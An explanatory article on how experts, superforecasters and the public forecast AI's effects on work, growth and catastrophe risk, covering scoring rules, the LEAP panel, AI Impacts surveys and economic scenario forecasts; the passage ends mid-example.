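# Expert Disagreement About the Societal Impact of AI, and Whether Forecasters Can Reach a Consensus

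## What a forecast and a consensus are, and who is asked

Forecasts of the societal impact of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of how AI will affect work, economic growth, public institutions and, at the extreme, human survival. Researchers collect them from people who build AI systems, people who study the effects, and people with a good record of predicting other things. Policymakers want these forecasts because they must decide on safety rules or job training years before they can see the technology's effects.

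*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on two groups of well-informed people who estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate was 20% in one group and 0.12% in the other, a more than 160-fold difference. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's yearly output under $1 trillion or its population under one million for at least a million years. Whether people who differ this much can reach a consensus depends partly on what they would have to agree about, because "consensus" can mean several different things.

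### Turning a belief into a forecast

A forecast attaches a probability, or a range of values with probabilities, to a stated event and a stated date, so that people can later check it, unlike a vague claim such as "AI will change everything." In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, for instance, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked respondents for the probability that AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of mathematical problems, by a given date. They also asked for the highest score that any AI model will reach on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. A single number would not show how uncertain a respondent is about that score, so each respondent gives a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. The respondent thinks the score has a one in four chance of falling below the 25th percentile, is equally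 likely to fall above or below the median, and has a one in four chance of exceeding the 75th percentile.

Researchers can also fix a probability and ask for a date, such as the year by which the respondent thinks there is a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at most mental work. People in the field call this forecast a timeline.

In a forecast, the choice of event matters as much as the number. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate three events that people often conflate when they discuss AGI. First, a system with a given ability comes into existence, probably inside the company that built it. Then businesses and the public start to use it. Finally, its use measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security.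 The first event concerns capability and the last concerns impact, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Forecasters call settling a question "resolution". Careful question-writers set the rule for resolution before anyone answers, specifying which data will be used, on which date, and what counts. Without such a rule, two people with opposite views can each claim afterwards that they were right. Even a written rule can fail, as when respondents misread a question about the use of AI in school lessons so often that Murphy and colleagues dropped it.

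### Scoring

Once questions have resolved, researchers can score the people who answered them. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If someone gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not, the squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the Brier score is (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065. Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. Brier's original formula counts the errors on "it happens" and "it does not happen" separately, which doubles every score for a yes-or-no question, so anyone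 comparing scores from two studies has to check which version each one used.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome discourages exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 100%, it is 0.30, which is worse. Without the squares, her expected score would be 0.42 if she reported 70% and 0.30 if she reported 100%, so a forecaster who wanted the best expected score would round every belief to 0% or 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting what she believes, and the Brier score has this property.

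Squared probabilities are hard to read, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose a Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage. Perfect foresight scores 100%, always forecasting 50% scores 50%, and the two-question example above scores about 74.5%. They first described the index as strictly proper, like the Brier score. After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute, which had published the proposal, conceded that it is not. On a single question, the index depends on the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, and a score based on that gap is not strictly proper.

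The best forecasters do much better than guessing, but their forecasts are still far from certain. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports an index score of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, a person with a top record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, and an average of 62.8 for ordinary people. The best specialised AI forecasting systems now reach 68.8, but they and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

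### What people can agree about

The simplest kind of consensus is agreement on the central estimate, which is also the easiest kind to misread. In an invented example, three panels of three people each forecast the share of American working hours in which people will use AI in 2035.

| Panel | Members' medians | Each member's own 25th to 75th percentile | Panel median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure and united | 29%, 30%, 31% | about 2 points either side of the median | 30% |
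| Sure but divided | 10%, 30%, 60% | about 2 points either side of the median | 30% |
| Unsure but united | 29%, 30%, 31% | from about 10% to about 60% | 30% |

A newspaper could report that "experts expect 30%" for any of the three panels. In the sure but divided panel, two of the three members think that figure is badly wrong. Members of the unsure but united panel hardly differ from one another, but each sees a one in four chance that the share will pass 60%. Everyone in the sure and united panel nearly rules that out. The last two panels disagree despite having the same median, and an official planning retraining programmes would want to know that.

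A narrow spread of views is a second, stricter kind of consensus, and it is separate from confidence. A forecaster's uncertainty is how widely that person spreads probability over the possible outcomes, while disagreement is how far apart different people's forecasts are. Statisticians can divide the total spread of a panel's views exactly into these two parts. The two are easy to confuse in published tables because both can appear as a range such as "9% to 30%". The interquartile range of the members' medians, which holds the middle half of them, measures disagreement. A range from the typical member's 25th percentile to their 75th measures uncertainty.

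People who disagree about how likely an event is can still agree on what evidence would change their minds. Suppose one person thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% and another thinks it is 1%. These are their priors, the probabilities they hold before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Suppose they also agree that AI systems have a 50% chance of failing a certain safety test if a catastrophe is coming, and a 5% chance if it isn't. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is ten, meaning that a failure is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

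To update, each person converts the prior into odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, and multiplies by the likelihood ratio. A prior of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If the systems fail the test, those odds become 10 to 4, or a probability of 71%. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, which become 10 to 99, or about 9%. If the systems pass, the two forecasts fall to about 12% and 0.5%. These four updated figures are conditional forecasts, which assume that something else has happened. Whether the systems pass is a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's forecast on a larger one. The two people interpret the evidence in the same way, but their forecasts are still far apart after they see it.

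People can also agree on what to do without agreeing in any of these other ways. One of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying and a 25% chance should get the same policy response, since both are far too high. Conversely, Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may act differently on it, because they weigh security against innovation differently and face different constraints.

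### Who answers

Most earlier surveys of AI experts drew on people who publish at the leading AI and computer science conferences. These researchers know how the systems work and where they fail. But they have no track record on AGI, as Sarma and colleagues observe, and nobody else has one either. People who chose the field may also be more hopeful about it than outsiders.

Murphy and colleagues recruited a wider range of experts, 339 in all. Besides computer scientists, the group included staff of AI companies, who may see what models can do before the public does, but whose pay and reputation depend on the industry they are judging. It also included economists, who are used to asking how long firms take to reorganise around a new technology, though few work with the inner details of AI systems. The policy researchers came from organisations as different as Brookings, RAND, AI Now and the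 Future of Life Institute. They follow the whole debate, and some have employers that campaign for a position in it.

The term "superforecaster" comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford recounts that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about fundamentals, and he began to collect predictions that he could check. The specialists did little better than chance. Later work found some people who did much better, and Tetlock called them superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues define a superforecaster as anyone who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or who earned a place through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their panel includes 60 superforecasters. Superforecasters earned their record mostly on geopolitical questions that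 resolved within about a year, and their skill at those may not carry over to an unprecedented technology several decades out.

Most members of the public have no special knowledge, but as workers, customers and voters they decide how fast AI spreads. Most of the 1,400 members of the public on the same panel were unusually diligent in earlier studies. The researchers weight the group's answers to match the US population.

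The experts who respond to a survey can differ from those invited. About 14% of the experts whom Murphy and colleagues first invited had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and in which worry about AI is common. Among respondents, the share was 28%. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. The researchers corrected for these differences by giving some answers more weight than others, and their main results barely changed. However, weighting can only correct for measured traits.

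### How researchers ask

A one-time survey can reach thousands of people and show how opinion is distributed across a field. But it records their views at a single moment, and views in this field quickly become outdated. Respondents tend to spend only a few minutes on it, and organisers usually pay the same for careless and careful answers, if they pay at all. Some respondents use their answers to express hopes or fears.

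In a forecasting tournament, participants answer a common set of questions, see one another's reasoning and compete for prizes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together specialists and superforecasters and also rewarded them for persuasive arguments. Organisers learn why participants believe what they do and whether argument changes their minds. Harford reports a finding by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes that taking part also tends to reduce political polarisation. Tournaments require weeks of work, so the groups are small and consist of people willing to do it.

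A repeated panel questions the same people repeatedly, a method economists have long used. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger recalls that the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. Karger is also one of the researchers behind the AI panel, which sends out five or six questions a month and plans to continue for at least three years. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey. Because the membership stays the same, a shift in the results means that people changed their minds. Questions that resolve soon also show who has been accurate so far, although it is not yet known whether those people will be more accurate about 2040. Panels also lose participants, and the number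 of experts completing this survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds.

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a 30% probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, pools its users' probabilities without any trading. Both react to news within hours or days, and the pooled forecasts on Metaculus have been well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happened. Both are poorly suited to distant questions. Traders' money is locked up until the question resolves, and those who bet on human extinction could never collect. A market with little trading is also cheap for a rich participant to manipulate. Finally, the organisers must replace a loose idea such as AGI with a narrower test that they can check. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the forecast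 dates earlier, since a narrow target is easier to hit.

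## How far experts, superforecasters and the public agree

To compare groups fairly, researchers have to ask them all the same questions at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues described. The panel began in June 2025, and by July 2026 the institute had run ten rounds of questions, which it calls waves. Experts and superforecasters give similar answers to most questions, while the public usually expects less change from AI. But experts disagree a great deal among themselves, and comparing group medians hides that.

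### How big a change people expect

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked panellists how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. It used the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their broad impact. Credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7. Electricity, a technology of the century, is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. Each panellist divides 100% among the levels, so someone who gives 50% to level 7 and 50% to level 8 has a mean forecast of 7.5.

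In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Both groups therefore see roughly a two in three chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity.

The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025, so it could see who had changed their minds. The means for people who answered both times were:

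| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In 2025 the superforecasters were almost exactly midway between the experts and the public, 0.36 of a level from the experts and 0.32 from the public. Nine months later, their distance from the experts had halved to 0.17, and their distance from the public had doubled to 0.64. The gap between the experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 over the same period.

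Superforecasters may have revised their forecasts because they had the most to correct. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and concluded that experts had underestimated AI, but superforecasters and the public had underestimated it more. If that is right, the public made a similar mistake to superforecasters but did not revise its view much, perhaps because its members follow AI news less closely.

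These changes are small, though, and the averages combine larger individual shifts in both directions. Of the participants who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The scale also only ranks the levels. A mean treats the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture, but nobody knows whether they are equal.

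Comparing the level each person considers most likely avoids this problem. Among experts who answered twice, the share choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters rose one level, from decade to century. So the two groups converge even without averaging.

### When people expect AGI

In Wave 8, the institute also asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the institute's summary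 gives a harder standard of top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a probability of 80%. Their estimates of when AGI will arrive were also close, at 2050 for the median expert and 2047 for the median superforecaster. But the typical expert is very unsure about the date. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, they see a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065, a 26-year range that is much wider than the three-year gap between the groups.

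The assumption also affects the date. Someone who gave the median expert's answer to every question would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065, so they would reach even odds somewhere between those years. The claim that "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition and makes the forecast sound earlier than it is.

The groups' forecasts differed more on a nearer and narrower milestone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. The institute asked when a system will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave an even chance of this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

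Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, reversing the pattern of the early waves. For the end of 2026, all three groups gave medians between 3 and 3.5 hours, roughly double the level when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The groups agreed about the next eight months but diverged on later dates, perhaps because they extrapolate the same trend for different lengths of time.

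### Whether AI will do good

People who agree on how much AI will change things may still disagree on whether they will like the result. When the institute asked in Wave 8 about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. Experts (72.7%) and superforecasters (69.8%) were also more likely than the public (48.6%) to expect AI to make people better at solving problems.

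Experts and the public disagreed more sharply about how AI would affect people's ability to make difficult decisions. Most experts (58.3%) thought AI would make people better at it. The public's most common answer was that people would get worse (39%), while 36.9% thought they would get better.

Experts were about as pessimistic as the public about AI's effect on personal relationships. 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. The experts' optimism about the country therefore did not extend to every question. They expected AI to help people think but to harm their relationships with one another.

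Despite its lower optimism, the public thought an AI disaster less likely than experts and superforecasters did in Wave 9, which ran in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, and the median member of the public gave it 35%.

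Superforecasters were thus both the most likely to expect a good overall result and the most confident that something will go badly wrong along the way. These forecasts are compatible, because an economy that AI has made better off on balance could still suffer a serious event, such as a cyberattack that costs $100 billion. The public expected less benefit and fewer large accidents, which fits its lower forecasts on the Richter scale.

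Experts and superforecasters also agreed on the chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median forecast in both groups was 50%.

Many questions in Waves 9 and 10 asked panellists for two conditional forecasts, one assuming that AI progress is slow up to 2030 and AI is only a capable assistant, and the other assuming that progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers differ greatly between the two cases. The health figures come from Wave 10, which ran in June and July 2026 and is covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

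| Median expert's forecast | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| US cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

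Two experts who seem to disagree about the risk, or one who seems to have changed sides between surveys, may therefore only have been thinking of different speeds of progress. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the danger because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

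The public's forecasts of disease deaths and life satisfaction followed much the same pattern as the experts'. Superforecasters and the public also expected deaths to fall more under rapid AI progress, though the difference between the two cases was smaller than for experts. Almost nobody expected AI to make people happier. When the polling company Gallup asked people in 2025 to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI advances, and no median exceeded 6.1. Forecasters pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic had hardly changed the average either.

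### Disagreement inside the expert group

The first three waves, in 2025, showed most clearly how far experts differ from one another. The median expert forecast large but not overwhelming change. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected people to use generative AI in 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Experts also expected that by 2030 AI would use 7% of US electricity and 15% of adults would turn to AI every day for companionship or emotional support.

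To test whether carelessness explained some of the gap, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other, which suggests that the public's lower forecasts are real opinions rather than careless answers.

Individual experts' forecasts varied widely around the medians. Asked how much of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs that AI helped to discover, a quarter of experts said more than half, and another quarter said less than 10%. A drug company that planned its research around the median would be using a figure that half of the experts think is far too high or far too low.

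Across all the questions that let experts express a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variance to disagreement between experts and 49% to uncertainty within each one. If experts agreed on a central estimate but each stayed as unsure as before, the variance would fall by about half. The standard deviation, which measures spread in the units of the forecast itself, is the square root of the variance, so it would fall by only about 30%. Even with that consensus, policymakers would still face most of the range they face now.

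It might seem natural to blame the disagreement on profession, with computer scientists on one side and economists on the other. In these waves it wasn't so. Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar medians, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. The experts disagree within each profession. (Economists' forecasts of growth are a separate matter.)

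People can make similar forecasts for opposite reasons. In Wave 4, from November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much capacity the world's largest data centres will have by the end of 2030. The median forecasts were 92 gigawatts for experts, 86 for superforecasters and 83 for the public, compared with 36 in 2024. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some forecasters attributed the building boom and high company valuations to a financial bubble, while others believed that AI agents will let companies earn far more without hiring. A fall in share prices would support the first view and weaken the second, so forecasters who agree today might disagree after seeing the same news.

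The experts mostly agreed that the heads of AI companies were too bullish in predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what share of LEAP panellists would choose each description as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow.

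The Forecasting Research Institute at first wrongly presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. An expert could be 90% sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the paper and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, but many people had already read the original wording.

### The surveys of AI researchers since 2016

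LEAP is too young to show how opinion has moved over a decade. The main source for that is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It asks people who have published at top AI venues, among other things, when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist. AI Impacts defines this as AI that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help.

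| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year with an even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 (2059 in the first report) | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% (10% on one wording) |

Timelines hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then shortened by 13 years within about a year. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 survey and the next one, and very likely contributed to the change. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even that survey is now old by the standards of the field.

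The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5% throughout. Critics have wondered whether this figure depends on how AI Impacts phrased the question. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the 2023 survey was asked such a question in two forms, and that three of the four versions gave a median of 5% and the fourth gave 10%. Other samples may differ a little. AI Impacts notes in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% from a similar question.

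Researchers can be uncertain even when their median forecast is steady. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Dividing the field into optimists and pessimists therefore obscures how many researchers take both possibilities seriously.

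The 2047 date also needs care because it is calculated from all the responses and is not a typical respondent's answer. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each researcher's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that fitting and averaging both require judgement. The survey also asked some researchers when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task, and their answers gave 2116. This 69-year gap comes largely from the wording.

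Adamczewski prefers to combine the answers about tasks and occupations and report the median researcher, who gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of researchers put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 60% or more, so "researchers expect it in 2047" describes very few of them.

AI Impacts' 2047 and LEAP's 2050 are close, but they don't confirm each other because the definitions differ. AI Impacts' version covers physical tasks and requires AI to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's covers only non-physical work and lets AI cost five times as much. LEAP's definition is easier to meet, and its panel answered about two and a half years later, yet the panel gave a later year. Different samples, a different method and the requirement that most panellists agree could all have contributed.

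### How the choice of sample moves the answer

Samples that include people close to the leading AI companies tend to produce forecasts of faster progress. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is an extreme case. Its researchers put the same questions to the company's staff and to US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

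Seeing new models early and having a stake in the industry may both have raised the staff's forecasts. The two groups' answers about jobs are also not fully comparable, because much of Anthropic's work is writing software, which AI does well. A nurse or a roofer would be right to give a lower figure even if they agreed completely with an Anthropic engineer about AI. The question about a Nobel-level discovery does not have this problem, and the gap on it is still 52 percentage points.

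Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The two groups may therefore roughly agree on how AI leads to job losses while disagreeing on how capable it will become.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that improves AI, which could make progress faster and faster. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies.

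In 2016, by contrast, half of the researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) thought the argument for such an "intelligence explosion" was probably wrong, and only 29% thought it was probably right. Nine years of progress may have changed people's minds, or the 25 hand-picked leaders may never have thought like the average conference author. Comparing the two studies can't distinguish between these explanations. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether opinions have changed, at least among its own members.

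Murphy and colleagues found that profession makes little difference, but their industry group included many people from outside the leading laboratories, and most of their questions concerned ordinary progress and adoption. People seem to disagree more about sudden acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which participants estimated how likely it is that AI will soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among people who specialise in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters. The relative gap between these two groups is smaller on most of LEAP's questions.

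The sample matters most when the organisers choose people for what they already believe. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited one group because its members worried about AI and the other because its members did not, so a large gap between the two medians was unsurprising. Leaders of AI safety organisations would resemble the worried group, since few people spend a career trying to prevent a disaster they consider almost impossible. Their views deserve attention because they have studied the question longest, but neither a survey of them nor a survey of the sceptics can show what AI researchers in general think.

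Broad samples such as LEAP and the AI Impacts surveys give a better picture of the whole field, but they also have gaps. About five in six of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not respond. If people worried about AI were more likely to respond, the median risk estimates would be too high, and if busy laboratory staff were less likely to respond, the timelines would be too long.

### Where the groups stand

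The table sorts LEAP's results by the kind of gap between groups. Groups differ in degree if they expect the same direction of change but not the same amount or speed. They differ in kind if their typical answers fall on opposite sides of 50%, or if most of one group holds a view that most of another does not. The entries are group medians, except for the Richter means and the shares of respondents.

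| | Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agree** | Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| | Capacity of the largest data centres, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| **Differ in degree** | Mean level on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| | Even chance that AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
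| | Share expecting AI to make people worse at forming relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| **Differ in kind** | Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| | Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

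## Whether the dispute is about AI or about the economy

Forecasters who disagree about AI's economic effects might disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how an economy responds to very capable AI. Different evidence would settle each argument. Forecasters will see from new models within a few years who was right about capability, but they could still argue for decades about how much firms, workers and governments will change.

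The growth forecasts are far apart. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collected 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The lowest comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) and the highest from a model by the research organisation Epoch AI. Industry insiders tend towards the upper end. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that growth could reach about 10% to 15% a year.

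Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over its current economic effect, the speed of adoption, or how easily AI services can replace human ones. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim and reached the opposite conclusion.

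### A survey that holds AI's abilities fixed

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 in industry and 25 in policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

Participants forecast growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, taking everything they knew into account. They also made forecasts conditional on each of three scenarios, similar to LEAP's, that describe what AI can do by the end of 2030 if progress is slow, moderate or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses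 people at most tasks, does years' worth of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios count an ability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but they don't specify how widely people use it. Two economists who both assume rapid progress but forecast different growth should therefore be disagreeing about the economy.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Each cell in the table shows the group's overall median forecast, followed by its median forecast if progress is rapid.

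| Group | Yearly GDP growth, 2025–29 | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% → 3.3% | 2.5% → 3.5% | 58.3% → 55.0% | 75% → 80% |
| AI experts | 2.5% → 3.7% | 3.0% → 5.3% | 60.0% → 54.0% | 75% → 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% → 3.7% | 2.5% → 4.0% | 58.2% → 54.6% | 74.5% → 75% |
| Public | 2.4% → 3.5% | 2.8% → 4.5% | 60.0% → 57.7% | 75% → 80% |

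These are big changes by ordinary standards. Under the economists' forecasts, the US economy in 2050 would be 25% larger with rapid AI progress than in their overall forecast. Labour-force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, was 62.6% in early 2025. If it fell to 55%, AI would account for roughly half of the drop, or about 10 million jobs. But the US economy also grew about 4% a year in the decades after the Second World War, and no group's median forecast is close to the 30% growth that some models produce.

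A forecaster's profession matters more here than on most of LEAP's questions. Economists and AI experts agree about growth up to 2030, but if AI progress is rapid, the AI experts expect 5.3% growth in the late 2040s and the economists expect 3.5%.

The economists also gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet their overall forecast was for growth of 2.5%, barely above the 2.4% average of the previous five years. Most official and private forecasters expected about 2%, so the economists were somewhat more optimistic than this comparison suggests. In their written explanations, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected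 generative AI to assist with only 24.2% of working hours in 2030.

### Dividing up the variance

Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the spread in these forecasts comes from each kind of disagreement. They used the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the law splits it into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Here Y is the outcome, such as growth, and S is the scenario. E means "the average of", and the vertical bar means "given". The total variance is the average variance within the scenarios plus the variance of the scenarios' averages.

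Each of the two parts contains some uncertainty within forecasters and some disagreement between them. Splitting both parts again by forecaster, F, gives four:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S, F)] + E[Var(E[Y | S, F] | S)] + E[Var(M | F)] + Var(E[M | F])

M stands for E[Y | S], the whole panel's average forecast for a scenario.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, consider only two scenarios, rapid and non-rapid AI progress. Ana forecasts overall growth of 4.4%, and Ben forecasts 2.8%. They could have reached these figures in two ways.

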